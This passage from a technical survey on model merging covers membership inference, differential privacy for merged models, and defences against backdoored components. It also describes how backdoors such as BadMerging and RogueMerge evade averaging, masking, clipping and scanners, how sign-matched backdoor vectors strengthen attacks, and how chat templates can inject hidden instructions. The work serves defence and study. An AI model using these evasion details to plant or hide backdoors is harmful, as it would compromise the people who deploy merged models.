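| No overfitting | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 pairs with enough information |
| Competitive model | Accuracy is within 5% of the best available | 12 of the 50 pairs with enough information |
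| Reliability | At least 95% of flagged records are real members when 10% of candidates are | 16 of 61 pairs |
| Affordability | The attack needs at most one extra model and modest computation | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all of the last four conditions at once. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions and that developers who defend against it may be giving up accuracy for little benefit.

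The reliability condition matters because most candidates are usually not in the training data. Let p be the share who are, TPR the share of those people that the test flags, and FPR the share of everyone else that it flags. The share of accusations that are correct is then:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

One attack in the review has a true positive rate of 7.3% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its positive predictions are correct almost 99% of the time if half the candidates are in the training data, and 89% of the time if only a tenth are.

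The disclosure condition is harder to defend. Jebreel and colleagues argue that if the data cover only part of a population, a person can claim that a matching record belongs to someone else, while if the data cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument works for a table with a few columns but is less convincing for a long clinical letter, which probably fits only one patient. When membership itself is the secret, as with a clinic's patients, an employer might also act on a suspicion well short of 95%.

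The review leaves generative models to future work, but a merged language model may be easier to attack. Without training anything, the attacker can compare it with the public base model, as Zaman and colleagues did with GPT-2. Fine-tuning also tends to leave stronger traces than pre-training because it uses small datasets, often repeating them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models much more vulnerable to membership tests, although LoRA may reduce how much they memorise. Pre-training data is much harder to detect. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), one attack did 2.5 times as well as chance on the smallest model, but its advantage shrank on larger ones.

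Membership inference remains unreliable for individual records. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that whether an attack classifies a record as a member can change with the random seed that sets the order of the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that different attacks identify largely different members, so an audit that uses only one attack can miss members that another would identify.

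The main reply to the sceptics is that an auditor doesn't need certainty about any one person. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses membership tests to check software that is claimed to be differentially private. If a test succeeds more often than differential privacy allows, the claim is false. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) shows that in some simple settings a successful attack needs many more samples from the population than were used to train the model, so an attacker who knows more about the population may succeed where an auditor failed.

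Both sides can be right, because a membership test may be too unreliable to prove that a particular patient was in the training data and still be good evidence that a merged model is unsafe to publish.

### Differential privacy for a merge

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

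Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number δ is a small allowance for failure. When δ is 0, ε = 1 means one record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, and ε = 3 means at most 20 times. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

Auditors use the same inequality to find a lower bound on ε. Let S be the set of models that a membership test flags as trained on a certain record. Suppose the test flags 20% of models trained with the record and 1% of models trained without it. Then e^ε must be at least 20, so ε is at least 3.0, and a developer who claims ε = 1 has made a mistake.

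Merging differentially private models causes no further privacy loss, as long as the person merging them doesn't use the private data again, for example to tune the merging coefficients. The total loss depends on whether the same people appear in more than one component's training data. Suppose one component has ε = 1 and another has ε = 3. If the same people are in both datasets, the total ε is at most 4, because basic composition adds the two values. If nobody is in both, each person affects only one component, so the total ε is the larger value, 3.

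This protection should also hold against a malicious component, provided the attacker prepared it without access to the victim's data. Merging is then a further calculation on a model that is already private, and no question to the merged model can extract more than ε allows. That would cover the attacks in both PhiMM and Merger-as-a-Stealer, although neither paper tested it. The usual guarantee is for a single record, however, so an email address that appears in hundreds of records gets much weaker protection.

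### Meeting a privacy target by merging

A developer may have several models trained on the same data with different values of ε, and then face a new privacy rule that falls between them. Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026), in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, propose two ways to meet the new target without retraining:

- Random selection chooses one of the models by a weighted lottery and releases it unchanged.
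- Linear combination releases a weighted average of the models, with weights that add up to 1.

For random selection, the developer needs to know only each model's privacy cost. The calculation uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant that averages over possible results and uses a number α to set how heavily rare, revealing results count:

ε_merged ≤ (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ πᵢ e^((α−1)εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the Rényi privacy loss of model i, and πᵢ is the probability of selecting it. With α = 2 and losses of 1 and 3, selecting each model with equal probability gives a loss of at most 2.4. Selecting the more private model 90% of the time lowers this bound to 1.5.

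We can't conclude from the privacy losses alone that averaging is safer than a lottery, even though it looks safer. Suppose a weight is always a whole number in one model and always a fraction below 1 in the other. If the values are 7 and 0.3, their average is 3.65. Anyone can double that to get 7.3, whose whole and fractional parts are the two original values.

Yin and colleagues prove that, in general, if nothing is known beyond each model's privacy guarantee, the guarantee for a linear combination of the models is no better than for publishing all of them. For two models with ε = 1 and ε = 3, basic composition gives ε = 4, a weaker guarantee than either model has alone. They also prove that a merging rule can guarantee a privacy level between those of the two models for every possible training method only if it almost ignores the less private model. If the rule uses no randomness and δ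 stays the same, it must ignore that model entirely.

More can be guaranteed when the developer knows how much noise went into training. In a simplified case, two models each contain the same average of people's data plus independent noise, with variances of 4 and 1. If the noisier model has weight λ, the noise in the merged model has a variance of:

4λ² + (1 − λ)²

At λ = 0.8 the noise variance is 2.6, and the merged model's privacy falls between that of the two originals. At λ = 0.2 the variance is 0.8, lower than in either original, so the merged model is more accurate but less private than both. This happens because merging partly cancels the noise but not each person's contribution, which is the same in both models.

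However, averaging two equally noisy models with equal weights hides someone whose data is in only one of them better than that model alone does. The average halves that person's contribution but reduces the typical size of the noise by only about 30%. Zaman and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, where averaging hid the unshared articles but not the shared ones.

For models trained separately with DP-SGD, Yin and colleagues limit the privacy cost of each training step to

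α · Δ² / (2s²)

where Δ is the most that one record can change the merged update, and s is the standard deviation of the merged noise. Adding up the steps gives the total.

The experiments tested both methods on small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, linear combination generally gave better accuracy than random selection at the same level of privacy. In a second experiment on photos of objects, some merged models beat all of their components. The analysis of linear combination assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model. It also requires each model's noise levels and its limits on how much any one record could influence training. A developer who trained all the models would have this information, but someone merging strangers' uploads usually wouldn't.

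### Private training makes models harder to merge

Differential privacy normally costs some accuracy, and merging can increase the loss. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, explain this with an approximation for how much a component's loss on its own task rises when it becomes part of a merge:

increase ≈ ½ · curvature · distance²

Distance is how far the merged weights are from the component's, and curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away. In the measurements, stricter privacy left components farther from the base model and with higher curvature.

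The proposed remedy, DP-Merging, changes the training rather than the merging formula. At each training step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates an update at that point and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. An additional term pulls the weights back towards the base model. The extra calculation on private data uses some of the privacy budget, but the additional term doesn't.

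With ε = 4, average scores (%) on sets of eight tasks were as follows, with ordinary private training on the left of each arrow and DP-Merging on the right:

| Base model | Separate private models | Simple averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 79.7 | 46.0 → 49.7 | 54.2 → 58.1 | 57.5 → 62.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images | 85.5 | 51.6 → 57.3 | 61.8 → 66.7 | 58.1 → 62.7 |
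| RoBERTa-Large, text | 80.6 | 72.6 → 73.9 | 71.8 → 74.2 | 74.3 → 76.5 |

DP-Merging's gains were consistent but modest. On ViT-B/32 with TIES, it recovered about a fifth of the 22 points lost in the merge. It helped more under stricter privacy, raising the score from 46.1% to 52.2% at ε = 1 and from 62.0% to 66.7% at ε = 8. Both parts of the method contributed, since at ε = 4 the score fell to 59.8% without the search for tolerant solutions and to 60.7% without the pull towards the base model.

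These comparisons don't isolate the effect of privacy, because they include no merges of models trained without privacy. Ilharco and colleagues kept 91.2% of the specialised models' accuracy when they added task vectors from eight models trained without privacy. Task arithmetic on ordinary private ViT-B/32 models kept 68%. The two studies trained their models differently, but the gap is large enough that privacy is plausibly a major cause.

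### Keeping some layers out of the merge

Partial merging withholds part of each model instead of adding noise. Participants merge their early layers, and each attaches its own later layers to the result. *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging to Model Clone* (Wu, Hao and Lim, ICML 2026) reported that merging 75% of the layers of ViT-B/32 kept at least 85.9% of the accuracy of a full merge.

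They then tested whether another participant could copy the private layers. The attacker adds new layers to the early ones, sends the victim's model about 100 queries and trains the new layers until their outputs match the victim's. Wu and colleagues count the attack as successful if the clone is more accurate on the victim's task than the partially merged model. They tried it on two tasks, recognising textures and classifying satellite images, with three sizes of CLIP:

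| What the attacker knows | Successes in six tests | Textures, ViT-B/32 (%) | Satellite images, ViT-B/32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.4 | 15.7 |
| Structure of the private layers | 0 | 2.7 | 48.5 |
| Some of the victim's data | 0 | 18.9 | 60.1 |
| Victim's early layers before merging | 0 | 37.3 | 53.7 |
| Structure and data | 2 | 49.9 | 65.5 |
| Early layers and data | 4 | 68.4 | 96.8 |
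| Early layers and structure | 5 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| All three | 5 | 62.9 | 96.3 |
| *Partially merged model, for comparison* | – | 52.8 | 67.7 |

Attackers with only one kind of knowledge never beat the merged model, though they sometimes came close. On the largest CLIP model, an attacker who knew only the structure scored 93.8% on satellite images, against 95.0% for the merged model. Attackers who knew everything often did worse than those without the victim's data.

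Participants in an ordinary merge know the model's structure, because they all start from the same base model. The victim's early layers therefore need the most protection. Wu and colleagues recommend having a trusted party do the merging, so that participants never see one another's layers.

A clone copies the victim model's abilities rather than its training records. Partial merging doesn't limit membership inference, because the shared layers still depend on private data. Abascal and colleagues attacked a shared part of this kind. Training those layers with differential privacy would limit membership inference, but would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

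## Finding and removing malicious components before or during a merge

Differential privacy and partial merging limit what a component reveals about its training data, but they don't address harmful behaviour that the component introduces. Someone who suspects that a component is malicious can reject it before the merge, weaken its effect during the merge or repair the merged model afterwards. Research on merging began with weakening harmful effects during the merge, because ordinary merging already weakens ordinary backdoors.

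### Cleaning a model by averaging it with others

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He et al., February 2024) proposed merging as a way to clean a suspect model. The defender finds other models that do the same job and takes a simple average of their weights and the suspect model's.

In most of the earlier merges, each component had a different task. Here all the models have learned the same task, so averaging them keeps the skill they share but dilutes a backdoor that only one has learned. In the earlier toy sum, a backdoor that adds 2 to a score of −1 would add only 0.33 in an average of six models, so the attack would fail.

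Arora and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older text model, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They made five backdoored versions, each with a different kind of trigger. The attack success rates (%) were:

| Models averaged | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Words typical of one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 100 | 100 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
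| Backdoored model and one clean model | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| All five backdoored models | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 |
| All five and one clean model | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 |
| *Clean model alone, for comparison* | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |

Even a clean model misreads some reviews that contain a trigger, so the last row is about the best any defence could do. The average of all six models came close to it, with an accuracy of 93% on ordinary reviews. Averaging five compromised models was also safer than averaging one compromised model with one clean one, because each backdoor had a fifth of the weight instead of half.

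Results on other tasks were uneven. On news topics, the average success rate fell from 91.0% to 2.8%, close to the clean model's 2.1%. On detecting offensive language, it fell from 96.8% to only 50.5%, although a clean model's rate was already 42.4%. On a question-answering task, it ended at 26.5%, compared with 15.4% for a clean model.

The defence needs enough suitable models to merge with. When Arora and colleagues averaged the rare-word model with a single clean model trained on a different collection of reviews, the backdoor still worked between 78% and 99.5% of the time. Averaging it with three such models reduced the success rate to 13.1%. Training length also mattered. When a backdoored model trained for nine passes over its data was averaged with a clean one trained for three, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time, probably because the backdoored model had moved further from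 the base model.

The method also assumes that any compromised partners have different backdoors. If four of six models shared a backdoor, the average would keep two thirds of it, and the toy score would be −1 + 1.33 = 0.33, enough for the attack to work. This could happen without coordination if several developers trained on the same poisoned public dataset.

A second assumption is that the attacker hasn't prepared for merging. BadMerging, which appeared later in 2024, describes an attack designed for merging that can survive even the same-task averaging this defence uses.

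### Masking suspicious weights

Averaging shrinks everything in a component equally. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (October 2024), Yang, Tang and colleagues tried to discard only the changes that carry the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues first merged six CLIP image classifiers, two of them with backdoors. Simple averaging left the attack working 93% of the time on those two tasks. The attack also spread to classifying pictures of house numbers, a task whose own component was clean. Its success rate there was 36% for the clean component and 73% for the merged model. They attribute this to weights that several tasks share.

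Their method, DAM (defence-aware merging), multiplies each task vector by two masks. A mask has one entry per weight. An entry of 1 keeps the component's change, and an entry of 0 discards it, which returns that weight to its value in the base model:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢ (M₁ ⊙ M₂ ⊙ τᵢ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. M₁ discards changes that make the tasks interfere with one another, and M₂ discards changes that seem to belong to a backdoor. With τ = (0.40, −0.10, 0.30), M₁ = (1, 0, 1) and M₂ = (1, 1, 0), only the first change remains.

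The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DAM computes a substitute. For each task it searches for one small alteration, Δᵢ, that misleads the merged model on many different pictures. A backdoored model tends to react to such an alteration much as it reacts to the real trigger. DAM then alternates between improving this substitute and adjusting the masks:

minimise over M₁, M₂: Σ [ H(M₁; Dᵢ) + α · H(M₁, M₂; Dᵢ + Δᵢ) ]

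Dᵢ is a set of unlabelled pictures for task i. H is the entropy of the merged model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety. DAM therefore needs pictures from every task and some computing time, but no labels or information about the attack.

These are the results (%) for merges with two and four backdoored components out of six. The attack success rate covers only the tasks with backdoored components, and accuracy covers all six:

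| Method | Two backdoored: attack | Two backdoored: accuracy | Four backdoored: attack | Four backdoored: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 92.8 | 72.3 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| Best earlier merging method | 70.8 | 85.9 | 44.5 | 86.6 |
| DAM | 64.5 | 85.2 | 34.0 | 85.9 |
| *Separate clean models* | 33.2 | 91.2 | 22.4 | 91.2 |

DAM reduced the attack's success rate by 6 to 11 points and accuracy by 0.7 points. This is a good trade-off, but the reduction is small compared with the attack success that remains. With two backdoored components, the earlier method, which learns its coefficients and a mask like M₁ without optimizing for safety, already achieved most of the improvement over task arithmetic. On satellite images, the backdoor still worked 86% of the time with DAM. The entropy measure may be partly responsible, because it rewards confident predictions, and a backdoored model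 makes confident predictions when the trigger is present.

Yang and colleagues also report that DAM withstands BadMerging, which raised attack success only from 35.8% to 36.4%. These figures are averages over all six tasks, so the rise on the one task under attack could be larger.

Other repair methods try to work without any data. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, a 2025 paper, describes one that prunes a copy of the backdoored model and then fuses the copy with the original.

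### Why some backdoors reinforce each other

In October 2025, Pawlak and colleagues gave a reason why averaging fails against attacks such as BadMerging. They compute backdoor vectors by subtracting a clean model's weights from a backdoored model's, the same kind of subtraction that LoBAM and Merge Hijacking use to build attacks. Adding more of such a vector to a clean model strengthens the attack without hurting accuracy, and subtracting it weakens the attack.

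The same study also compared the vectors of different attacks. Backdoor vectors from separate BadMerging attacks, which all use "inherent triggers" based on weaknesses in the base model, had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.72, depending on the dataset. The similarity was 0.39 to 0.47 for BadNets, which uses fixed patterns, and 0.54 to 0.56 for clean task vectors for the same task. Adding one BadMerging vector to another made the first attack more successful, especially when the two differed only in the patch's position or the random seed. Two attackers unaware of each other could therefore strengthen each other's backdoors in the same merge, rather than cancel them out.

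An attacker can exploit this by combining several backdoor vectors into one and keeping only the entries that have the same sign in all of them. In an average with nine clean models, this raised BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 97% on CIFAR100 and from 84% to nearly 100% on ImageNet100. Keeping a random selection of entries instead gave only 36% and 93%, so most of the gain on CIFAR100 came from choosing entries with matching signs. The same step raised BadNets' success rate from almost zero to 12% on CIFAR100 and 29% on ImageNet100.

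The proposed defence turns the similarity against the attacker. The defender trains a simple backdoor of their own, with a fixed patch and any dataset, computes its vector and subtracts that vector during the merge. If the unknown backdoor points partly in the same direction, it gets weaker. With the better of two such reference backdoors, the attack success rates (%) were:

| Attack | CIFAR100, before → after | ImageNet100, before → after |
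|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | 27.3 → 16.6 | 84.0 → 65.3 |
| Combined backdoor | 97.2 → 89.2 | 100 → 99.8 |

The defence lowered accuracy by less than half a point, but it had little effect on the stronger attack. It needs no knowledge of the attack, but it works only to the extent that the two backdoors resemble each other, although Pawlak and colleagues describe it as free of assumptions. They have tested it only on image models.

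### Training a component to counteract the backdoor

The subtraction defence edits weights directly. Zhu and colleagues argue that this can't cleanly separate a backdoor from useful skills, because the same weights contribute to both. In June 2026 they proposed Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), which instead works on the model's internal features, the numbers it computes from a picture just before choosing a class.

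The defender, who does the merging, doesn't know which component is malicious but has a "shadow" dataset of 10,000 labelled images from ImageNet, which need not match any of the merged tasks. The defender uses it to train an extra component and blends that into the finished merge:

θ_new = θ_base + (1 − α) τ_merged + α τ_anti

A larger α gives the new component more influence, at the expense of everything the merged model learned from the others.

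LFPM trains the new component in two stages. It first divides the features into a part that determines the correct class and a part that doesn't. It then learns an addition to the picture that changes the second part as much as possible while leaving the first alone. This addition serves as the trigger, as the altered pictures do in DAM.

In the second stage, LFPM trains the component so that blends of old and new features still lead to the correct class y, even with the disturbance present:

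minimise over θ_anti: average over t of L( h( (1 − t)·g(x′; θ_merged) + t·g(x′; θ_anti) ), y )

Here x′ is the disturbed picture, g computes the features and h turns them into class scores. LFPM counters BadMerging with the attack's own feature interpolation, so that the defence works for any α, and it relies on the same cross-task linearity. During training, LFPM also searches for the most harmful nearby version of the disturbance, so that small errors in the approximation do less damage.

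Zhu and colleagues merged six image tasks with task arithmetic. Besides success on the attacker's target task, they measured how often the patch changed the merged model's predictions on the other five tasks. The results (%) were:

| Defence | BadMerging: accuracy | Target task | Other tasks | LoBAM: accuracy | Target task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 98.4 | 69.6 | 58.4 | 86.1 | 59.0 |
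| Subtracting a backdoor vector | 42.9 | 64.2 | 58.5 | 38.8 | 8.6 | 52.7 |
| PAM, an older general defence | 46.7 | 4.4 | 22.0 | 52.2 | 3.1 | 24.3 |
| LFPM | 58.7 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 54.5 | 3.8 | 26.7 |

Against BadMerging, LFPM is clearly the best of these. Against LoBAM, it is no better than PAM on safety but slightly better on accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 5 points under BadMerging, but the loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on CIFAR100 didn't change, while accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.2% to 45.7%.

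The subtraction defence did far worse here than in Pawlak and colleagues' tests, where it barely reduced accuracy. They had merged ten models for one task, so nine clean copies of the skill could make up for whatever the subtraction removed. In a merge of six different tasks, each skill comes from only one model.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the attack to counter LFPM, but its success on the target task rose only to 2.4%. That is encouraging, although the same people designed both the defence and the attack on it. LFPM relies on the frozen final step of a CLIP classifier, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform on language models.

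*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) applies the idea of merging with a clean partner to language models. The defender trains a small LoRA adapter on clean examples, instead of looking for a clean model on a hub, and merges the result with the suspect model using SLERP. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of the prompt's keywords to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

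On two text classification tasks, Lethe reduced the success rate of every backdoor that Chen and colleagues tried to below 7%. Fine-tuning on clean examples did as well or better against some attacks. But on Llama 2, a backdoor that needs several triggers at once still succeeded 100% of the time after fine-tuning, while Lethe cut its success rate to about 3% and 7% on the two tasks. In chat, the most persistent attack still worked 8% to 16% of the time after Lethe was applied, depending on the model.

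Unlike an ordinary merge, however, Lethe's setting involves a user who has paid an outside company to fine-tune a model and still has the original training data. Lethe needs 5% to 10% of that data. Someone who downloads a stranger's component usually has none of its training data, though synthetic examples worked about as well as real ones. The main tests also used only ordinary poisoning and weight editing, not methods like RogueMerge that train a component to survive dilution.

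### Scanning adapters before the merge

A scanner could spare the defender the repair by rejecting the component first. The simplest kind reads the weights without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look at four matrices in one layer's attention part and compute five numbers for each. The most intuitive is how much of the adapter's change lies in a single direction:

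E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

The singular values σ, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its r independent directions. Values of 6, 1 and 1 give E = 0.75, while 3, 3 and 2 give 0.375. A backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it may concentrate the change in fewer directions than a broad skill does.

A simple classifier then learns to separate benign adapters from poisoned ones using all twenty numbers. For each of three small base models, it trained on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters and classified 100 new ones without error. But the new adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade the scanner. The test is also small for judging false alarms on a hub, since zero among 50 benign adapters is compatible with a true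 rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, the scanner would flag more than 50 benign adapters among the 958 usable ones for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct.

The choice of matrices leaves another gap. LoRATK puts its backdoor in the feed-forward part of each layer, which this scanner doesn't read.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares a scanner that inspects an adapter's weights with one that runs the adapter. The adapters were trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect prompt injections. With 25 poisoned training examples, about 4% of the total, the backdoored adapter missed every injection that contained the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed near 95%.

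The weight scanner measures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies from one matrix to another. On the original model, it separated good and bad adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 100%. The AUC fell to 65% on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did. On a small Llama model it was 56%, although related measurements still worked there. A defender would therefore need a supply of known good and bad adapters to recalibrate such a scanner for every base model and adapter rank.

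The behavioural scanner adds various phrases to the start of harmful prompts and checks whether any make the adapter misbehave. Its settings carried over to both other models. Someone has to choose the phrases, and the results depend on that choice. The AUC was again 100% when the phrases resembled the trigger. It fell to about 92% when they didn't, and the scanner then detected 83% to 87% of bad adapters without false alarms.

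Choosing prompts to test for a backdoor is difficult. One backdoor used a reference to a technical standard as its trigger. At full strength, the adapter reacted to 96% of prompts with other references to the same series of standards, but to only 17% with similar-looking references to other series. On the Llama model, an adapter trained with the same trigger reacted instead to a common word in the trigger. Lelle concludes that a defender can't test for "structured citations" in general and has to guess the right words.

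### How RogueMerge fares against existing defences

In the most demanding tests so far, Zhang and colleagues tried a range of defences against RogueMerge, an attack that trains its component to withstand the worst interference a merge is likely to cause.

Norm clipping limits the length of a task vector. If τ is longer than a limit c, the defender replaces it with τ·c/‖τ‖, which keeps its direction. Fine-tuning means training the attacker's component further on clean instructions before the merge. In distillation, the component learns from the answers of a smaller clean model. The last defence prunes the weights that matter most for the attack, which requires examples of the attack itself. The attack success rates (%) under task arithmetic were:

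| Defence | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 49 | 69.8 | 78 |
| Clipping, loose limit | 80 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 67.7 |
| Clipping, medium limit | 40.5 | 44 | 40.3 | 68.3 |
| Clipping, tight limit | 0 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.3 | 49 | 58.3 | 77.3 |
| Distillation | 59.8 | 45 | 65.5 | 74 |
| Pruning | – | 45 | 63 | 37.3 |
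| *Clean merge, approximate* | 0 | 34 | 14 | 7 |

Only tight clipping removed the backdoor, but it also lowered the merged model's average usefulness from 132% to 112% of the base model's, below the 123% of a clean merge. Zhang and colleagues call this trade-off prohibitive. The trade-off looks less severe at the medium clipping limit, which cut the backdoor's success by more than half and left usefulness at 123%, the same as in the clean merge.

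With the tight limit, the rate of successful prompt injection fell from 49% to 36.7%. The clean merge already obeyed about 34% of injected instructions, so the limit removed roughly four fifths of what the malicious component had added, and usefulness was still 121%. Zhang and colleagues also write that clipping leaves prompt injection largely unaffected, and the fall does look modest when measured against zero instead of the clean merge. System prompt extraction is the exception, since it survived every limit. They suggest that it doesn't depend on large weight changes.

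Fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor, and more fine-tuning didn't help. Distillation reduced the backdoor's attack success rate to 59.8%, which is still too high for practical use.

Detection worked no better than repair. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine distance between each task vector and the others in the same merge. For jailbreaking, the malicious vector's average distance was 0.9634, within the benign range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. When they grouped all the vectors into malicious and benign, the groups overlapped almost completely, with a separation score of 0.02, where 1 would be perfect. However, cosine distance ignores vector length, and they didn't try a trained scanner like the one from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues.

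BAIT scans language models for backdoors. It uses the model's output probabilities to reconstruct text that an attacker might have chosen as the target, then scores how strongly the model favours that text. RogueMerge's target scored 0.38, far below BAIT's alarm threshold of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to training on simulated merges, which blurs the signal that BAIT uses. Another scanner, GenLLMGuard, attempts to reconstruct the trigger, but the real one wasn't among its top twenty candidates.

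A defender can find the three attacks that don't use triggers by trying known attack prompts on the component or the merged model. But an attacker who expects such tests can adapt the component to pass them.

### Choosing checks at each stage

No single check covers all the published attacks. What each one needs also limits who can use it:

| Stage | Check | Access needed | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
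| Before | Read the adapter's weights | The weights, plus known good and bad adapters for the same base model | Unfamiliar backdoors, and changes in parts it doesn't read |
| Before | Try attack prompts and possible triggers on the component | Ability to run the component | Triggers nobody guesses, and attacks that appear only after merging, such as MergeBackdoor and SMOKE |
| During | Average several models for the same task | Enough suitable models | BadMerging, LoBAM and any backdoor that several models share |
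| During | Mask suspicious weights with DAM | Unlabelled data for each task | Much of the backdoor, even in its own tests |
| During | Limit the length of task vectors | All the task vectors | System prompt extraction by RogueMerge |
| After | Blend in a protective component | Labelled images for LFPM, clean text for Lethe | Unknown for merging attacks on language models |
| After | Scan for a hidden target with BAIT | Output probabilities | RogueMerge's backdoor |
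| After | Run safety tests on the merged model | Ability to run the model | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |

For someone merging language models on an ordinary budget, the last check is the best place to start, since it applies to the model that people will use. Merging takes little compute, so the person can improve the check by repeating the merge with each component left out in turn and comparing how every version does on the same tests. A component like RogueMerge's jailbreaking one should stand out. The comparison would also expose a TrojanMerge pair, since removing either half breaks the combination. It wouldn't find a triggered backdoor, for which the defender still depends on clipping, dilution or a lucky guess at the trigger.

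These studies did not test any of the defences in the table against PhiMM or Merger-as-a-Stealer. To detect a component that extracts personal data, a safety test must include prompts that request such data, such as the details of invented people planted in the training data.

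## Scanning, signing and tracing models on public hubs

The checks described so far test how a model behaves or look for unusual patterns in its weights. A hub can also audit the files it hosts, who uploaded them and which models they were derived from. Such audits can cover far more uploads than behavioural tests, but a component with a backdoor in its weights can pass every one of these audits.

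### What file scanners look for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through an antivirus program, ClamAV, each time someone changes a repository. ClamAV is a general tool and doesn't recognise attacks that exploit pickle files, which can run code while they load. A separate scan therefore reads each pickle file without running it and lists the outside functions the file would import, and the site highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

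The site also displays results from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, code inside a model file isn't always malicious, so JFrog's scanner tries to work out what the code would do. Cisco has announced that it will scan every public file on the site with an updated version of ClamAV. If no scanner finds a problem, the site labels the model "Safe". Otherwise it shows the most serious verdict.

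*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much malicious code was on Hugging Face. Its scanner, MalHug, extracts suspicious code from a file and traces what it would do, such as collecting passwords and sending them elsewhere. MalHug ran for three months on a copy of the site at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about 1 in 7,800. Of these, 76 were in pickle formats and 15 used custom functions in Keras, a machine learning library. Some were harmless demonstrations by other researchers, so fewer than 91 were real attacks.

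A list of dangerous functions makes a poor detector because it can flag harmless calls and miss attacks. In the same study, one function accounted for 91% of all the suspicious calls in models and datasets, and Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs argues that a fixed list can't keep up as threats change.

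Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested the scanners with working attacks. They had found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and in Skops, a library that Hugging Face promotes as a secure way to share models. Each flaw let a model file run code, usually as soon as someone loaded it. Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded one exploit for each, with Hugging Face's permission. The site labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the sixth.

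Both "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" for them when it should have reported that it couldn't check them. JFrog's scanner flagged harmless Keras models whose custom function did nothing, and the site then labelled them "Unsafe".

Such labels may influence users more than they should. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and direct contact, so the exact share is not a reliable estimate for users in general.

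By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models, a far higher rate than Zhao and colleagues' 1 in 7,800. The two groups used different criteria, and most of Protect AI's reports probably concern risky features rather than attacks.

Even a perfect code scanner would not detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because weights contain no code. The "Safe" label therefore means only that the scanners recognised no dangerous code, and a BadMerging or RogueMerge component could receive it without any scanner error.

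### Hidden instructions in chat templates

An attacker can also change a language model's behaviour by editing its chat template, without changing its weights or directly running code on the user's computer. The template is a short program that comes with the model. Before every reply, it turns the conversation into the exact text that the model reads, with marks that show who wrote what. An edited template can add instructions that the user never sees.

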